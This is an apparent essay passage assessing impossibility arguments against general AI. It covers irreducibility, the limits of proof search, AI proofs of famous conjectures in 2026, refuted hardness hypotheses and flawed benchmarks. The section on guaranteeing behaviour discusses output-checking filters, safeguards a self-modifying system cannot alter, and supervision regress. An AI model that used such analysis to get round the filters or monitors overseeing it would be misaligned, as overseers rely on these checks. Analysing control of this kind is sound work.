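Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Starting from a row with one black cell, the pattern looks intricate, but we can work out any cell in the millionth row directly by comparing the binary digits of two numbers. Under Rule 30, a cell becomes black in two cases: if its left neighbour was black and both the cell and its right neighbour were white, or if its left neighbour was white and at least one of the other two was black. From the same starting row, the middle column looks random. Wolfram suspects that it has no comparable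 shortcut, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling the question. Irreducibility was therefore still a conjecture even for this simple rule, although theorists have proved that some other computations cannot be sped up much.

A large network's answers may well be irreducible in this sense, but we can still find out how a language model will answer a question by running it for a few seconds and reading the answer before anyone acts on it. The difficulty is that we cannot do this in advance for every question.

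We can also prove general facts about a process whose details we cannot predict. Under Rule 30, the black cells spread by at most one cell per step in each direction, so after 1,000 steps every cell more than 1,000 places from the start is still white. Similarly, we may have to run a chess program to learn its next move, but we can prove that the move will be legal if the program checks every move against the rules.

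### Building a system and guaranteeing its behaviour

Melo and colleagues recommend designing AI systems so that such proofs are possible. In one of their designs, a separate program checks each of the model's outputs and replaces any it rejects with a default answer known to be acceptable. Everything the system returns then meets the program's criteria, and nobody has to verify the network itself. However, the check has to run on every output, and the guarantee is only as good as the criteria. A program can reliably keep a number between 0 and 1, but nobody can write one that recognises all harmful advice.

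Gumbau Mezquita accepts that we can check one fixed finite system, but argues that a general AI would keep modifying itself. An extension of Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether its next modification will preserve a safety property. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be permanently certified as safe. But a filter that the system cannot modify is a counterexample, because every output must still pass the filter's check however much the network behind it changes. Gumbau Mezquita thinks such safeguards sacrifice generality. But people cannot rewrite their own brains at will, so a general AI does not need unlimited self-modification to match them.

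Gumbau Mezquita also argues that only another general AI could supervise a general AI, and that this supervisor would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This does not hold for every task, since a simple proof checker can confirm a mathematical proof that it could never have found, whatever system wrote it. The worry is more serious for tasks such as business strategy, where judging an answer can take as much intelligence as producing it.

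None of these results prevents anyone from building general AI. Developers train large models without being able to prove what they will do, just as employers hire people without such proof. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that impossibility results such as Rice's theorem rule out 100% guarantees of security, a much weaker claim than saying the systems cannot exist.

Majumdar identifies one route to general AI that might be blocked, in which a system repeatedly improves itself and certifies each new version as generally intelligent. But a system could instead test each version and keep those that do better. The tests would not certify general intelligence, and they could miss harmful changes.

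## What AI systems up to 2026 show about the claimed barriers

Nobody has built a general AI, so no experiment can yet settle whether one is possible. But several of the impossibility claims also imply that AI systems will fail at particular kinds of task, and we can compare those predictions with what systems have done. Mathematics is a good place to start because the solution to an open problem cannot be in a model's training data, and a computer can check a formal proof.

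### The argument from proof search

The philosophers Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, argue that AI will not make it much easier to settle open questions in mathematics. They rely on three premises:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the theory of computability and complexity accurately measures how difficult it is.
2. By that measure, it is extremely difficult.
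3. If a problem is that difficult, no computer that we can build and use will solve arbitrary instances of it.

The second premise rests on proved theorems. No algorithm can determine, for every statement, whether it has a proof from axioms strong enough for ordinary mathematics. An algorithm can decide every statement of Presburger arithmetic, a much weaker system that has addition but no multiplication. But Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that, for some constant c above zero and all large enough n, any such algorithm needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statements of length n. If c were 0.1, a statement of 100 symbols could take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, or about 10³⁰⁸. Rabin inferred that "very often, perhaps even almost always", a short statement would be impossible to settle in practice.

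The first premise is more doubtful, because these theorems concern arbitrary statements, while mathematicians choose which questions to study. Dean and Naibo take this objection seriously. They compare the chosen questions to 2-SAT, an easy special case of SAT, and accept that it would matter a great deal if a computer had already settled a longstanding open question.

In 2024 Dean and Naibo knew of no such case among famous problems. They examined three lesser results, including one about whole numbers with a² + b² = c². In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues used a SAT solver to prove that we can colour the numbers from 1 to 7,824 red and blue so that no such a, b and c all have the same colour, but that we cannot do this for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. Their proof took up over 200 terabytes. Dean and Naibo regard all three results as products of brute-force search, and point out that each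 has a simple logical form, so a search can confirm it by finding one suitable finite object. They contrast these results with famous open questions such as the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem.

### The proofs of 2026

As late as April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* described AI's new results as comparable to published research but called none of them a world-beating breakthrough. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September another OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that solutions to these equations for fluid flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite, in finite time. According to The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*, this took about 10,000 AI agents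 88 hours.

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results, which the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, called one of the biggest days in mathematical history. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. It concerns systems of equations of the form

xᵢ − xⱼ = bᵢⱼ (mod p),

where the b's are given and we have to find the x's. If all the equations can hold at once, this is easy, because after guessing one x we can work out the others from it. The conjecture states that if only 99% of them can hold at once, it is NP-hard to find values that satisfy even 1%, provided that p is large enough.

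The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. At first she compared OpenAI's write-up to the work of someone on psychedelics. After studying it for a month with Khot and other experts, she explained the proof in a three-hour lecture, which Aaronson (2026) describes in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*. She said the main innovation was a new code, a way of representing information with built-in redundancy, and showed where earlier attempts with older codes had got stuck.

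The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given value can be from a standard estimate. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that its model Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had made progress on a related problem in the attempt. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved it, in 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

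### Why proof search is still hard in the worst case

These proofs do not contradict any of the theorems that Dean and Naibo cite. Settling the Riemann hypothesis requires a proof or disproof of one statement, not a method that works for every statement. A problem can be undecidable in general even if millions of its instances are easy.

The questions mathematicians study also have far more structure than random strings of symbols. They usually come with related theorems, solved special cases and methods that worked on similar problems, and a model can learn from all of these. Some questions may also be easier than they look. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for difficulty, and he expects language models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

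Brute force, in the ordinary sense of trying everything, does not explain the results either. If each line of the Riemann proof contained only ten bits, there would be more than 10^52,000,000 possible texts of that length. A search could succeed only by concentrating on a tiny fraction of them, which requires a strong inductive bias. Dean and Naibo use "brute force" more broadly, for any refinement of generating candidates and testing them. Claude's work may fit that description, but so does the work of a mathematician who tries one idea after another. We cannot tell how difficult a problem is for a method just from knowing that the method is brute force in this broad sense.

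Dean and Naibo's second and third premises therefore still stand, but the first does not. Worst-case complexity turned out to be a poor measure of how hard it is to settle the questions mathematicians care about, and the prediction that AI would not substantially reduce this difficulty was proved wrong within about two years.

We do not know what share of open problems AI can solve, because companies have more reason to announce successes than failures. AI has also made proofs easier to find than to understand. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

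The length of the proof is also evidence about accumulating errors. If a model made an uncorrectable mistake in one line out of 10,000, its chance of writing 17.4 million correct lines would be about 10⁻⁷⁵⁶. Lean makes such proofs possible because it rejects invalid steps, which the model can then correct. People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they meant, as Gasarch (2026) points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, but that requires reading a statement and its definitions, not millions of lines of proof. Few other kinds of work can be checked so reliably and easily, so success in mathematics may not carry over to them.

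### Hardness assumptions can fall

In October 2026 AI systems refuted several well-known hardness assumptions, although not the ones on which the arguments against general AI mainly depend.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the numbers and then, for each one, looks for two others that bring the sum to zero by moving inwards from both ends of the list. That takes about n steps for each number, or n² in total. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two of n places, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. After decades without a substantial improvement on either method, many theorists adopted the hypotheses that no algorithm could lower either exponent.

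*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes the conjectures that 3SUM requires essentially quadratic time and that all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) requires essentially cubic time. The running-time exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

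The algorithm solves a different problem, computing only certain entries of the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. Theorists had already proved that a fast method for this problem would also speed up 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths. They took this as evidence that the problem was hard, and many considered a version of it one of the most reliably hard problems in the field. After Claude found a fast method for it, existing reductions converted that method into faster ones for 3SUM, shortest paths and many other problems.

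The practical gain is tiny. For a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1% of the running time, even if each step is as quick as before. Halving the running time would require about 10³⁷⁶ numbers.

The P ≠ NP conjecture is unaffected, because 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths were already in P and Alman and Vassilevska Williams's algorithm does not speed up SAT.

Later in October, an OpenAI model did find a faster method for SAT and so refuted the exponential time hypothesis. For formulas with n variables and three variables per clause, Aaronson gives the new running time as roughly

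exp(n/√(log n)).

This eventually grows more slowly than cⁿ for every c above 1, which the hypothesis ruled out, but still faster than any polynomial. P ≠ NP therefore remains possible, and SAT remains NP-hard. The refutation affects the result by Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag that efficient inference in Bayesian networks requires bounded treewidth, because their proof assumed the hypothesis. Inference in arbitrary networks is still NP-hard, but some networks whose treewidth grows slowly may be easier than that result suggested.

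The new SAT algorithm has no practical use either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with over 39,000 digits. Refuting a hardness hypothesis, like proving a hardness theorem, can therefore leave real tasks as difficult as before.

AI systems have also turned some conjectures about hardness into theorems. The Unique Games Conjecture is itself a statement that a problem is hard. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It compares two quantities that we can compute from a square table of numbers. The determinant is a sum of products, some with plus signs and some with minus signs,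 and the permanent is the same sum with only plus signs. A polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough for the determinant. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an n-by-n table requires at least

exp(c · (log n)^(4/3))

operations for some constant c above zero. This equals n raised to a power that slowly grows without limit, so no polynomial is enough.

These results are a reason to be careful with arguments that rest mainly on nobody having found a better algorithm. But they do not support the view that hard problems generally turn out to be easy. Refuting P ≠ NP would require a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem, and none of the refutations comes close to that.

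### What benchmarks measure

Mathematics has fixed rules, whereas Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail in open-ended surroundings that keep changing. Critics often point to AI's rising scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), but Landgrebe and Smith reply that many of these scores are unreliable.

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix real problems that users reported in open-source software. The best models scored nearly 80%, but in February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. It had audited 138 tasks that a strong model could not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected working solutions. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests that those solutions were in the models' training data.

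Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, while tests that reject correct solutions make it look worse. The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, where we would expect many of the faulty ones to be. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The audit is a good reason to distrust small differences between high scores, but it does not show that models cannot fix software.

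SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark, includes code that is not public. Leading models at first scored about 23% on it, compared with over 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that part of the gap arose because the new tasks were longer and harder.

They also criticise Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous answers from two models. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If a company tests 20 equally good versions and random error typically shifts a score by ten points, the highest-scoring one will look about 19 points better than it is. Such problems illustrate Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

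Landgrebe and Smith do not treat these faults as evidence for their own thesis, because they accept that a bad benchmark does not show that an ability is missing.

### Tasks that were not in the training data

They do predict that better tests, using non-ergodic data that are kept out of training and continually renewed, would show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material".

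Taken literally, this is already false. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was absent from all training material because nobody had found it. Quantum computing provides another example. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture that implies a limit on how much faster quantum computers can answer yes-or-no questions about random data. In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof obtained with an internal Claude model. Aaronson reports that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone over it and understood it.

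Landgrebe and Smith could reply that both examples come from fields with fixed rules and definite answers, and that their argument is about work that has neither. The evidence on such work is more mixed. In the measurements described earlier, the tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time take a person only about three hours. Landgrebe and Smith also cite outages at Amazon in March 2026 as an example of the damage AI-generated code can do, but concede that language models are very effective for programming if people carefully review the output.

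They are especially confident that no suitable training data could ever exist for practical intelligence, the largely unconscious skill with which people move and handle things. But developers already train robots on recorded human demonstrations and on practice in simulation, so some relevant data does exist. That doesn't settle whether such data can ever prepare a robot to work in a stranger's kitchen, which is much more complex than a simulation.

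A decisive test would have to put a system in an unfamiliar job for months while its colleagues, tools and instructions changed, and compare it with a newly hired person. Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests which developers cannot optimise for will prove them right, but they are also confident that nobody can design such a test for reliability in changing conditions. So even if a system did well in the job, they could conclude that the test was compromised. To make the prediction testable, they would have to agree in advance on what result would count against them.

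### Predictions and results

The other claims vary in how much they predicted about actual systems.

| Claimants | Prediction | Could anyone test it by 2026? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lucas and Penrose | For every machine, people can see some truth that it cannot | Only by naming such a truth for a particular machine | Nobody has named one for a current AI system |
| Dean and Naibo | AI will not make open questions in mathematics much easier to settle | Yes | Wrong for several of the most famous questions |
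| Landgrebe and Smith | Machines cannot cope with what is absent from their training data | Yes for well-defined tasks, only partly for open-ended ones | Wrong for well-defined tasks, unsettled for long open-ended work |
| van Rooij and colleagues | Existing systems are "decoys" that do not even meet the theorem's low standard | Yes for existing systems, but not for how errors grow with n | Wrong about the low standard |
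| LeCun | Errors accumulate until long outputs are unreliable | Yes | Often right without checking, wrong when a system can detect and correct its errors |
| Sikka and Sikka | A language model fails at tasks that need more computation than it performs on the prompt | Yes | Wrong for models that write out steps or run code |

Van Rooij and colleagues could still be right that no feasible method produces a system that behaves like a person in every respect. Success at particular tasks cannot refute their theorem, but the remaining weaknesses of AI systems do not confirm it either, since a robot may drop a cup because of a mathematical barrier or because its developers need better data.

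The table omits the results from Rice's theorem and network verification because they imply no prediction about what AI systems can do.

Experts who expected no mathematical barrier also misjudged the pace of progress. In January 2026 Gasarch, a complexity theorist, thought a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was still 10 to 20 years away, but it arrived the same year. Forecasts of general AI may be less prone to such surprises, because a general AI would also have to do work whose quality no program can check.
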